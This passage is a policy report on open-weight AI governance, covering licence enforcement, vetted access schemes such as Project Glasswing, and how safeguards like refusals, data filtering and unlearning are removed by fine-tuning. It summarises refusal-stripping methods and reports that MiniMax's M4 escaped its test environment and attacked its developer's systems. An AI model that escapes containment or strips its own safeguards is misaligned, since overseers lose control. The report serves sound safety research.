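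Meta seems to have come closer than any other developer to stopping harmful use through licence terms. It sent a single email, a legal notice about derivatives of Llama, to Heretic, a project that makes software for stripping the refusals out of language models. Heretic then removed the derivatives from every repository it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. No court tested Meta's claim, and copies that other people had made were unaffected.

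An earlier attempt relied on copyright alone. In March 2023, after the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 repositories. Websites have good reason to comply with such notices whether or not the copyright is valid because, as GitHub explains, American law protects them from liability for their users' infringements as long as they follow a formal takedown process. But users can file an objection, and the site may then restore the material unless the complainant sues. People contested Meta's notices, and Meta eventually gave up as the model spread.

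### How terms disappear on the way to users

Later recipients of a model can obey a use restriction only if it reaches them. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often licence terms are carried over when programmers build models into software. They collected the licence labels of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face, up to April 2025, then searched GitHub for Python files mentioning any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They used a program to analyse each file's structure and keep only files with commands that run a model. This left 136,375 software projects, which used 6,999 different models.

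The researchers counted 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and a project (35.5%) as violations of the model's licence. In 85% of the violations, a model with a machine-learning licence had ended up in a project with a permissive licence, such as MIT. The machine-learning category covers licences written for machine learning, including those with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of links from models in this category led to a project with a licence in the same category, compared with 91.9% for models with permissive licences.

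The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. On the same links, an earlier study's rules flag violations in 1.1% of cases and the European Union's licensing tool in 3.2%, because neither accounts for the special terms of AI licences. Jewitt and colleagues assume that an application must include the model's original terms. But many small programs contain no weights, only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them. Llama's licence requires anyone who distributes the model, or a product that "contains" it, to include a copy of the terms, and it is debatable whether these programs contain it. The figure may therefore overstate legal breaches, but it is better evidence that users of the finished software rarely see the restrictions.

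Copied and altered weights offer a clearer test because their makers plainly redistribute the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licence labels of parent models and their derivatives among about 2 million models on Hugging Face. When derivatives of Gemma carried a different label from their parent, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's bans, such as the one on sexual chatbots. Google's terms let developers choose a new licence for their own changes but require them to keep the bans. Some of these developers may have included the right document and picked the wrong label. The others broke their duty to pass on the bans and left later users with no notice of terms that a court might otherwise have enforced against them.

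Jewitt and colleagues suggest that convenience and limited knowledge of licences explain the violations they found. They calculate that the projects could resolve 86.4% of these violations by choosing a compatible licence. Better labels and automatic warnings on model hubs could therefore restore many of the missing terms, but someone who removed terms on purpose would ignore the warnings.

### The open-source objection

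Many open-source developers oppose use restrictions on principle. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, published by the Open Source Initiative, accuses Meta of misusing the term, and commenters on the article point out that Llama 4's licence excludes Europeans. People living in the European Union and companies based there get no rights to Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, although they may use finished products that contain them. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Open Source Initiative argues that the licence discriminates against groups of people, because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's special permission, and against fields of activity, because it bans certain uses.

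The rule for large companies and the exclusion of Europeans have no obvious safety purpose, and a developer could leave them out while still banning harassment. The objection about fields of activity applies to any ban, including sensible ones. In practice, a ban burdens honest users, while fraudsters ignore it. A clinic with too few doctors, for example, may give up on a useful tool because the licence forbids medical advice. Henderson and Lemley give the example of safety researchers, who often need to remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do. Llama 3.2's terms forbid this, with no exception for good-faith research.

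A company also writes its terms without a vote or an appeal, and may write them for its own benefit. Llama 4's licence ends automatically if the user sues Meta, claiming that the model infringes their intellectual property. In August 2026, a termination clause also caused a dispute over OpenMDW 1.1, a licence for AI models that its backers had submitted to the Open Source Initiative. One participant in the review thread *For Approval* argued that the clause would make it harder for people to sue AI developers over training data. For these reasons, Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid.

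### What use restrictions can still do

The objection that licences don't prevent misuse applies most strongly to people determined to cause harm. Licence terms have more influence on companies, which have lawyers, customers and something to lose. Databricks, which hosts models for businesses, lists each model's licence and use policy and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. The security company CrowdStrike reproduces the Llama 3.1 licence in its product documentation, as the licence requires. Meta answers detailed questions about its terms, explaining, for example, that developers may train Llama for languages it doesn't officially support if they follow the licence and the use policy.

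A company may obey an unenforceable licence term to avoid an expensive lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley also cite research showing that people feel bound by contracts even when the law wouldn't enforce them. A licence can also prohibit conduct that American law cannot, because the constitution protects much hate speech and disinformation from government bans.

Use restrictions also give a developer grounds for asking a hosting company or hub to remove a derivative. Either can justify the removal more easily if the derivative's maker broke written terms, though hub takedowns have the limits described earlier. This works best on makers who want to keep a public presence, such as the Heretic project.

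Finally, terms help to assign blame. If a company builds a harassment tool on Llama, it can hardly claim that Meta approved. But the terms also protect the developer. Google's terms make users solely responsible for what Gemma produces, and Meta's require a user to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues over that user's conduct. Meta also cited its use policy to NTIA when the agency was considering rules for open-weight models. Policymakers should give such a policy little weight unless the developer can show that it looks for breaches and acts on them.

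Google gave up these uses of a licence when it moved to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. It probably lost little protection against anonymous misusers, who could ignore the old terms at almost no risk. It lost more protection against businesses that want to do something harmful but legal, because they are no longer bound by a contract that forbids it.

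## Can a developer share a system with chosen users before, or instead of, everyone?

A developer can approve users one by one and give them more access than it gives the public. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can cut off anyone who misuses it, but if it sends users the weights, it depends on every one of them to keep the file from spreading.

### What approved users receive

The simplest arrangement is vetted hosted access. Users apply, and the provider checks who they are and what they want the model for before opening an account. They can then send requests to the model, but they never receive the weights. The provider can record the requests and close the account.

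People apply because approved accounts often have looser limits than public ones. A penetration tester, for example, breaks into a client's network at the client's request to find its weak points, and needs a model that will write working attack code. The American company Anthropic started a Cyber Verification Program for such users. It lets security professionals work "without certain safeguards" against cyber misuse, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

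Hosted fine-tuning lets users change a model that stays on the provider's servers. Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines, lets customers choose the training data, the loss function (the formula that scores the model's mistakes) and the training loop (the steps in which a program corrects them). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that this gives users most of the benefits of openness, while the provider can still monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. It acknowledges that someone misusing a model can get more out of it by fine-tuning than by sending requests alone. A provider can inspect the training data and test the altered model, but a patient customer could spread harmful training over many batches that each look harmless. The provider's control also matters only for models whose weights are unpublished, because a customer who loses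 access to a hosted copy of an open-weight model can download the original and train it elsewhere.

Safety researchers may need white-box access, which means that they can examine and change the model's internal workings. They can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a text, and see what happens when they alter them. Thinking Machines lists three discoveries that researchers made because they could study open weights directly:

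- A program can search for strings of text that defeat a model's refusals.
- Removing a single direction from a model's activations can stop it refusing.
- Refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of the answer.

All three help developers build better safeguards, but they also show people who want to misuse a system where to attack it. A developer could therefore ask researchers to report a weakness to it some weeks before they publish their findings.

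A developer can give researchers white-box access without sending them the weights. Researchers can run their own code beside the model on a machine the developer controls, and take away only their results. The size of the weights then offers some protection against theft. If researchers may export one gigabyte a day, smuggling out the 61-gigabyte file of the larger gpt-oss model would take two months. For a model with 2.74 trillion weights, stored at four bits each, it would take almost four years.

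With a vetted download, an approved institution signs an agreement and receives the weights. It can then do anything with them that the public can do with an open-weight model, and the developer sees only what the institution reports. The agreement can require secure storage, a list of staff with access, and deletion at the end of the project. These promises are easier to enforce than a public licence because the developer knows who made them, but they do not bind anyone else who obtains a leaked copy.

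### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. In February it published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, and held back the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. It published two intermediate sizes in May and August and the largest in November. Before publishing the larger versions, it shared them with a few universities so they could study the risks.

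OpenAI reported the results in November. Readers found the model's writing convincing, giving the largest version 6.91 out of 10 for credibility in a Cornell University survey. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

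The last finding has two possible explanations. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI could not tell which was right from the nine-month wait. Withholding a model also gains only as much time as others need to build a similar one. In August 2019, two young computer scientists published their own copy of the largest version of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

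In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for copies. Meta decided on each application separately and allowed only non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Within another week, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta sent takedown notices but failed to contain the leak. In July, it published the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted the licence.

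### Why one recipient is enough

Suppose that each recipient has a probability *p* of leaking the weights, and that what one recipient does has no effect on the others. The chance that one recipient keeps them safe is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a developer shares a model file with 200 recipients and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. To bring that down to 5%, each recipient's chance of leaking the file would have to be less than 1 in 3,900.

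The formula assumes that recipients are independent, which they often aren't. If all 200 kept the weights with one cloud company, and the only danger was a 1% chance of a break-in there, the chance of a leak would be 1% instead of 87%. The value of *p* is also a guess. The true value is higher when more employees can reach the file, when they keep it longer, and when the model is famous, because fame attracts more thieves. Meta had so many recipients that a leak was likely even if nearly all of them behaved well.

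The same formula gives the chance that an intruder gets into at least one account for a hosted model. But the intruder can use the model only until the provider closes that account, and cannot give the model itself to others.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations. On the day of the announcement, a small unauthorised group that met in a private Discord channel reached the model through a contractor's systems by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for the contractor. Fortune (2026) wrote later that month that the group still had access and had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the intrusion affected its core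 systems.

The group got in even faster than the people who leaked LLaMA, and stayed in until at least the first press reports. Anthropic could not revoke the group's access until it learned of the intrusion, and revoking access doesn't take back any attack code the model has already written for an intruder. But the group had no copy of the weights to post on a message board. Thieves could still steal a hosted model's weights from the developer, but the developer has to guard only its own systems, not those of 200 other organisations.

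### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public because it believed no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent such a model from causing severe harm. Instead, it gave hosted access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own code before attackers had a comparable one. This resembles an old custom in computer security, in which someone who discovers a flaw tells the software's maker privately and waits, usually for 90 days, before publishing it.

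By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. By October, the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

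Most of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that the company withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic replies that the details would help attackers until users have installed the fixes. The results for open-source software have had a partial outside check. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

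Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send fewer reports because they needed time to write the fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 reported findings by November, with 217 marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

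*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 fixes as the result of the whole project. That can't be right, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws. Companies that repair their own code also work faster than volunteers, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But even if the count is far too low, early access seems to have helped well-staffed companies much more than the volunteers whose code those companies also use.

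Early access helps defenders only to the extent that they repair flaws before others have comparable models. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. Anyone using one of those models could then find and exploit flaws that maintainers had read about but not repaired.

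### From hosted access to open weights

Thinking Machines wants to use limited access as a route towards publishing weights. Its proposal, from 2026, starts with a small group using a hosted model, then gives the public monitored access, and may end with open weights. Along the way, different groups receive different things:

1. Defenders get early hosted access, as in Glasswing, to find weaknesses and repair them.
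2. Vetted defenders get hosted fine-tuning, so that they can build tools such as filters that recognise harmful requests.
3. Vetted safety researchers get white-box access, to study how the model fails and how dangerous it could become.
4. The public gets monitored access, so that the developer can see what people try to misuse the model for before it gives up control.

The company adds that these steps need not come in a fixed order or end in publication. At each point, the developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports. It should consider the state of the world's defences as well as the model, so a model too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later. Thinking Machines admits that although defenders learn by using capable models, giving more people access also creates more chances for misuse. The developer must also move through the stages quickly, or defenders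 will be preparing for a model that newer ones have overtaken.

The proposal doesn't define the conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines lists as open questions what evidence would justify a step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what change in a model's abilities or accessibility should cause a pause, and how to measure whether defences are ready. It plans to publish more detailed rules. Until a developer answers these questions, it can claim that the evidence supports almost any decision, including one made for commercial reasons.

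A usable condition would specify a measurement and a threshold in advance. For example, a developer might promise to keep a model's weights private until maintainers have fixed 90% of the high and critical flaws it reported to them. Glasswing was far below that threshold in May, with 75 of 530 fixed, or 14%. The threshold is debatable, but outsiders could check whether the developer had kept its promise.

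Thinking Machines published the weights of its first open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, without taking them through all these stages, after tests suggested that they would add little to the risk from existing models. Staged release takes time and money, and makes sense mainly for models that can do something new and dangerous.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. It points out that developers have no shared standard for this decision, so one company can openly publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A careful developer's delay then protects people only until a less careful competitor releases a comparable model.

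### MiniMax M4

The Chinese company MiniMax launched M4 in December 2026. On its website, MiniMax says the model has 2.74 trillion weights, 66 billion of them active for each token, and calls it the most intelligent model the company has ever trained. It ranks M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models. According to *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (Antipov, 2026), the company also acknowledges that M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign models.

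MiniMax started with hosted access for paying customers. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported that the company plans to publish the weights once its own staff and outside evaluators have tested the model's safety, and that it hopes to finish testing within weeks. Z.ai had earlier held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

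MiniMax had reason to be cautious with M4. During testing and training, the model found previously unknown, high-severity flaws in widely used open-source code and broke published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken. It also combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's systems, which the company then strengthened. These details come from Ma (2026), *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. Anthropic's June prediction that models similar to Mythos Preview would appear within 6 to 12 months therefore looks reasonable, although MiniMax's account does not establish that M4 is as good at hacking.

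MiniMax reduced some of M4's cyber abilities in the public version. It plans a separate "Cyber edition" for approved security research institutions, according to TrustList's directory entry *MiniMax M4*. Ma describes the recipients as a limited set of compliant research institutions within China, but does not say whether they will use the model on MiniMax's servers or receive its weights. MiniMax can close an institution's account if it hosts the model, but if it sends out the weights, a single leak would release the abilities it held back from the public version.

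The limits on the public version may not last once MiniMax publishes the weights. Filters on its servers would not apply to copies run elsewhere, and fine-tuning might restore abilities that MiniMax had removed through training.

The planned evaluations will work as a safety condition only if a bad result can stop the release. Announcing a hoped-for date makes the release harder to stop, since customers and investors now expect the weights within weeks. A few weeks of hosted use will also help only if the danger appears in that time, as in the value-of-waiting example.

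### Who gets approved?

Vetting tends to favour large and well-connected organisations. In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and required them to meet its security requirements. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This approach protects many people quickly, which is sensible when each approval takes time. But a small company that makes software for rural clinics would not qualify, and might be less able to defend itself than a bank. Early access also gives a security firm an advantage over competitors without it. MiniMax's plan excludes institutions outside China.

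Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. By June it had announced roughly 200 partners, at most about one in a thousand of those expected to need the tools.

Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program in October into a single scheme with three levels of access. Under the expanded scheme, vetted security professionals can test Anthropic's most powerful models with fewer safeguards (Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams*, 2026). With separate levels, a provider can require less of someone who wants help reading suspicious code than of someone who wants working attacks. Anthropic also started a programme for defenders of industrial systems, such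 as the computers that control factories.

Some people can benefit from a model without having access to it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service that sends reports of code flaws to open-source projects that opt in. Volunteers can qualify without a security department, but they have to check the reports themselves because nobody reviews them before they are sent. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Thinking Machines plans to offer grants to people who use Tinker to study safety or strengthen defences.

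How widely a developer can share a model depends on whether it hosts the model or lets vetted users download it. If it hosts the model, it can approve applicants it doesn't know, because it can limit what they do at first and close their accounts if they turn out to be dishonest. With downloads, each new recipient adds to the chance of a permanent leak, so the developer has a safety reason to choose a few institutions it already knows. Hosted access is therefore fairer, at least for dangerous models.

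Hosted access makes independent researchers dependent on the company whose model they study, though. The company can see their experiments, change the model halfway through, or turn down an applicant who has criticised it. Approval can also be informal. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that qualified researchers can ask for access to another MiniMax model by email. A developer could reduce this dependence by publishing its criteria, giving reasons when it refuses someone, and keeping the version under study available until the research is finished. It could also let an outside body, such as a university consortium, decide on applications, while keeping the power to close an account in an emergency.

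## Can safeguards be built into a model so that they survive copying and retraining?

An exact copy of a model keeps its built-in safeguards, but retraining can remove them. The most durable method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Even so, in the models researchers have tested, someone with suitable data could reverse this with less than $100 of computing.

### Why refusals are weak protection

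A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. This changes whether the model answers, but the facts it learned in pretraining stay in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety fine-tuning is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

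People who have the weights can remove refusals cheaply, and many share the modified models. Casper and colleagues report thousands of public text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Thinking Machines therefore does not treat refusals as a lasting safeguard for open weights.

A stronger safeguard has to remove the ability itself and make it hard to restore. It can't make restoring the ability impossible, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Researchers often measure resistance by the number of training steps needed to restore the ability. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and a program adjusts the weights slightly.

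### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that was never trained on text about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to uncover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

Pretraining data contains hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to use little computation on each one. This filter worked in two stages. The first checked each document for words on a list that another language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these words, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples read the remaining documents and rejected those it classified as dangerous. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

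The researchers then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the word list caught. This was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and must have included a lot of harmless biology. For a milder version, they applied both stages to the last 50 billion tokens, which restored some of the harmless documents.

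The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would also tend to know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing scores 25%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that does not show the model the options together, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of ability in 53 subjects outside biology, or in tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

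The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text the filter had removed, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, while safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

### How much protection is 10,000 steps?

The original training used about 1,800 times as much text as this attack. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker who already had a suitable set of texts could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that computing power is not much of an obstacle, because anyone able to run 100 training steps could run a few thousand more.

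They expect the texts to be the harder part. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and those cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker would need experts to find or write texts that are actually dangerous. The argument is reasonable, but nobody has established how good the texts must be for the attack to work. An attacker also needs to collect them only once and can then reuse them on every new model.

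The filter also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Someone who connects such a model to a search engine could therefore get around part of the filter.

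O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That holds for a single fact in an abstract. But a real project requires choosing between dozens of papers and noticing when two conflict, which a model might help a beginner do. A model that knows nothing about the field may also be bad at this, since human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

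Filtering training data is less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at removing knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from the training data of small models, and some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a filter can catch most of them. A model can be abusive without any precise knowledge, and it may need to have seen abuse to recognise it. Filtering is therefore likely to help less against harassment or hate speech than against the misuse of knowledge about viruses.

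### Filtering larger models

Today's leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the ones O'Brien and colleagues trained, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. If an article about cheese mentions a disease, a token filter can remove the medical words and leave the rest.

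They measured each filter's effect by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. Matching the largest model trained with a document filter would take about a thirtieth of the computing used to train that model. With a token filter, it would take less than a seven-thousandth. In both cases the gap grew with model size. The token filter slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the neighbouring subject, but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

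Rathi and Radford also tested an old objection, that a model must know about a danger to refuse questions about it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Apparently it only needed to distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

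These results are encouraging, but MiniMax's M4 has about 1,500 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. Casper and colleagues also cite a study that found data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, which is bigger than the models tested here. They suspect that success depends on details of the filter. Developers seldom publish those details, such as how much data they removed or how they checked the result, so a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence until someone has tried to retrain the model.

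### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to prepare the finished model for an attack. The developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve little. It tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

*U*(θ) − λ × average of *H*(*a*(θ)) over the simulated attacks *a*

Here θ is the model's weights and *U*(θ) is its performance on useful tasks. *a*(θ) is the weights after attack *a* has altered them, and *H* is performance on harmful tasks. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for safety. A typical round of training goes like this:

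1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on harmful material for a limited number of steps.
2. Measure how well the altered copy does the harmful task.
3. Work out which change to the original weights would have made the copy do worse, and make a small change in that direction.
4. Train the original on ordinary tasks as well, so that it stays useful.

In an example with invented scores, Model A gets 70 on useful tasks. On a harmful test where guessing gives 25, it scores 25 as released and 65 after an attack. Model B gets 66 on useful tasks, and on the harmful test it scores 25 as released and 35 after the attack. With λ = 1, the formula gives A 70 − 65 = 5 and B 66 − 35 = 31. B is much safer to publish, even though the two models look equally safe at release.

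In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues presented a method of this type called TAR and reported that it strongly resisted fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other research teams later found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. In terms of the formula, *H* rose after real attacks, and *U* fell even without an attack. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it needs a lot of computing power and is delicate to train.

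Other defences have followed the same pattern. Their inventors often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack them, the best last several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. The few that last longer tend to make the model worse at other tasks.

One likely reason is that the formula averages only over attacks the developer has thought of. A real attacker can choose different data or training settings, and a defence against one attack may do nothing against another. Simulated attacks also have to be short, because the developer could hardly run more than a few rounds of training if each contained an attack of 10,000 steps. Casper and colleagues suggest using more varied attacks, or starting during pretraining instead of afterwards, but they also consider it possible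 that no method can remove some kinds of knowledge from a finished model.

### Unlearning: does the knowledge disappear?

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge of a subject from a trained model. One of them, RMU, trains the model to produce activations that point in a random direction when the text is about the unwanted subject, which makes its answers on that subject useless. For other text, it trains the model to keep its activations as they were. A related method, circuit breaking, trains the model to produce activations for harmful text that are at right angles to the original ones.

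The models score badly on the unwanted subject after this treatment. Two experiments suggest that they still contain the knowledge but cannot retrieve it, rather than having lost it.

O'Brien and colleagues took models with circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no special biology material. The safeguard quickly stopped working. General articles could hardly have taught the models so many specialised facts about biological threats, so the models must already have contained most of them. Models trained on filtered data learned nothing measurable about the subject from the same articles. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could therefore remove an unlearning safeguard without meaning to.

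Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text it took to bring their largest models up to the level of an unfiltered one:

| Safeguard | Medical text needed, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Filtering whole documents | 1.5 times as much |
| Showing the model medical tokens but not training it to predict them | 3 times as much |
| Removing medical tokens | 13 times as much |

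The unlearned model started out much worse at medicine than the filtered ones, then improved almost at once. Anyone who tested the models only as released would have called it the safest of the four. The table also shows a much smaller advantage for document filtering than the tenfold one *Deep Ignorance* reported. The two studies differ in subject, model size and attack, so the tenfold advantage may not carry over to other filters.

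Unlearning can still stop a model from using information in its prompt, which filtering can't do. Models with circuit breaking failed to answer questions about biological threats even when the prompt contained the answer, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best across most attacks. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model and then gave it the relevant text, none of the safeguards held, alone or together. Training a model on false information about biological threats worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the model's test scores.

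### Models with removable parts

Filtering training data requires a developer to decide before training what knowledge to withhold from every user. A vaccine laboratory may need the virology that a public model should lack, and training a second model for the laboratory would double the cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM that produces both versions in one training run.

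GRAM adds small modules to the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the main part of the model learns only some of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. MiniMax plans a similar division for M4.

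Roland and colleagues used GRAM to train a model with 800 million weights and separate, deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and held up better than unlearning when the researchers fine-tuned the model to recover the subject. Producing five versions of the model with GRAM took a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module reduced performance on its subject more as model size increased, while the reduction on other subjects stayed small.

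The attack in these tests was mild. It used about half a million tokens, 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues expect a more determined attacker to recover part of the missing ability. The complete model also needs protection, because anyone who stole its weights would have the modules too.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Biologists were among the first to publish models with dangerous data left out. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was likewise trained without a large set of viral proteins.

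In 2025, Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes of the kind its developers had excluded from its training data, and some of its potentially dangerous abilities improved. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no version of Evo 2 trained on the full data exists for comparison, so nobody can tell whether fine-tuning restored all of the lost ability or only a little.

The researchers therefore trained their own pairs of models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, using the design of an older protein model called ESM-2. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The researchers tested whether each model could fill in missing parts of a protein, predict the effect of a mutation, and work out which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds.

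As intended, the filtered models were worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, at least in the larger sizes, and about as good for other proteins. Enlarging the models from 8 million to 3 billion weights improved their predictions of mutations in both kinds of protein. The filtered models gained as much from this as the unfiltered ones for non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

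The researchers largely undid this protection by fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing proteins, which restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

Getting the data is less of an obstacle here than with language models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the models, or to the most dangerous data, instead of relying on the filter. They add that their tests measure how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins. Nobody yet knows how to translate such scores into the risk that someone will make a dangerous virus.

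### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a filter to hacking. Its model Kimi K3.1 Pro is an improved version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, according to Kimi, Moonshot's product website. During development, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at breaking into software, though nobody had set out to train it to do so. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material scattered through the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks.

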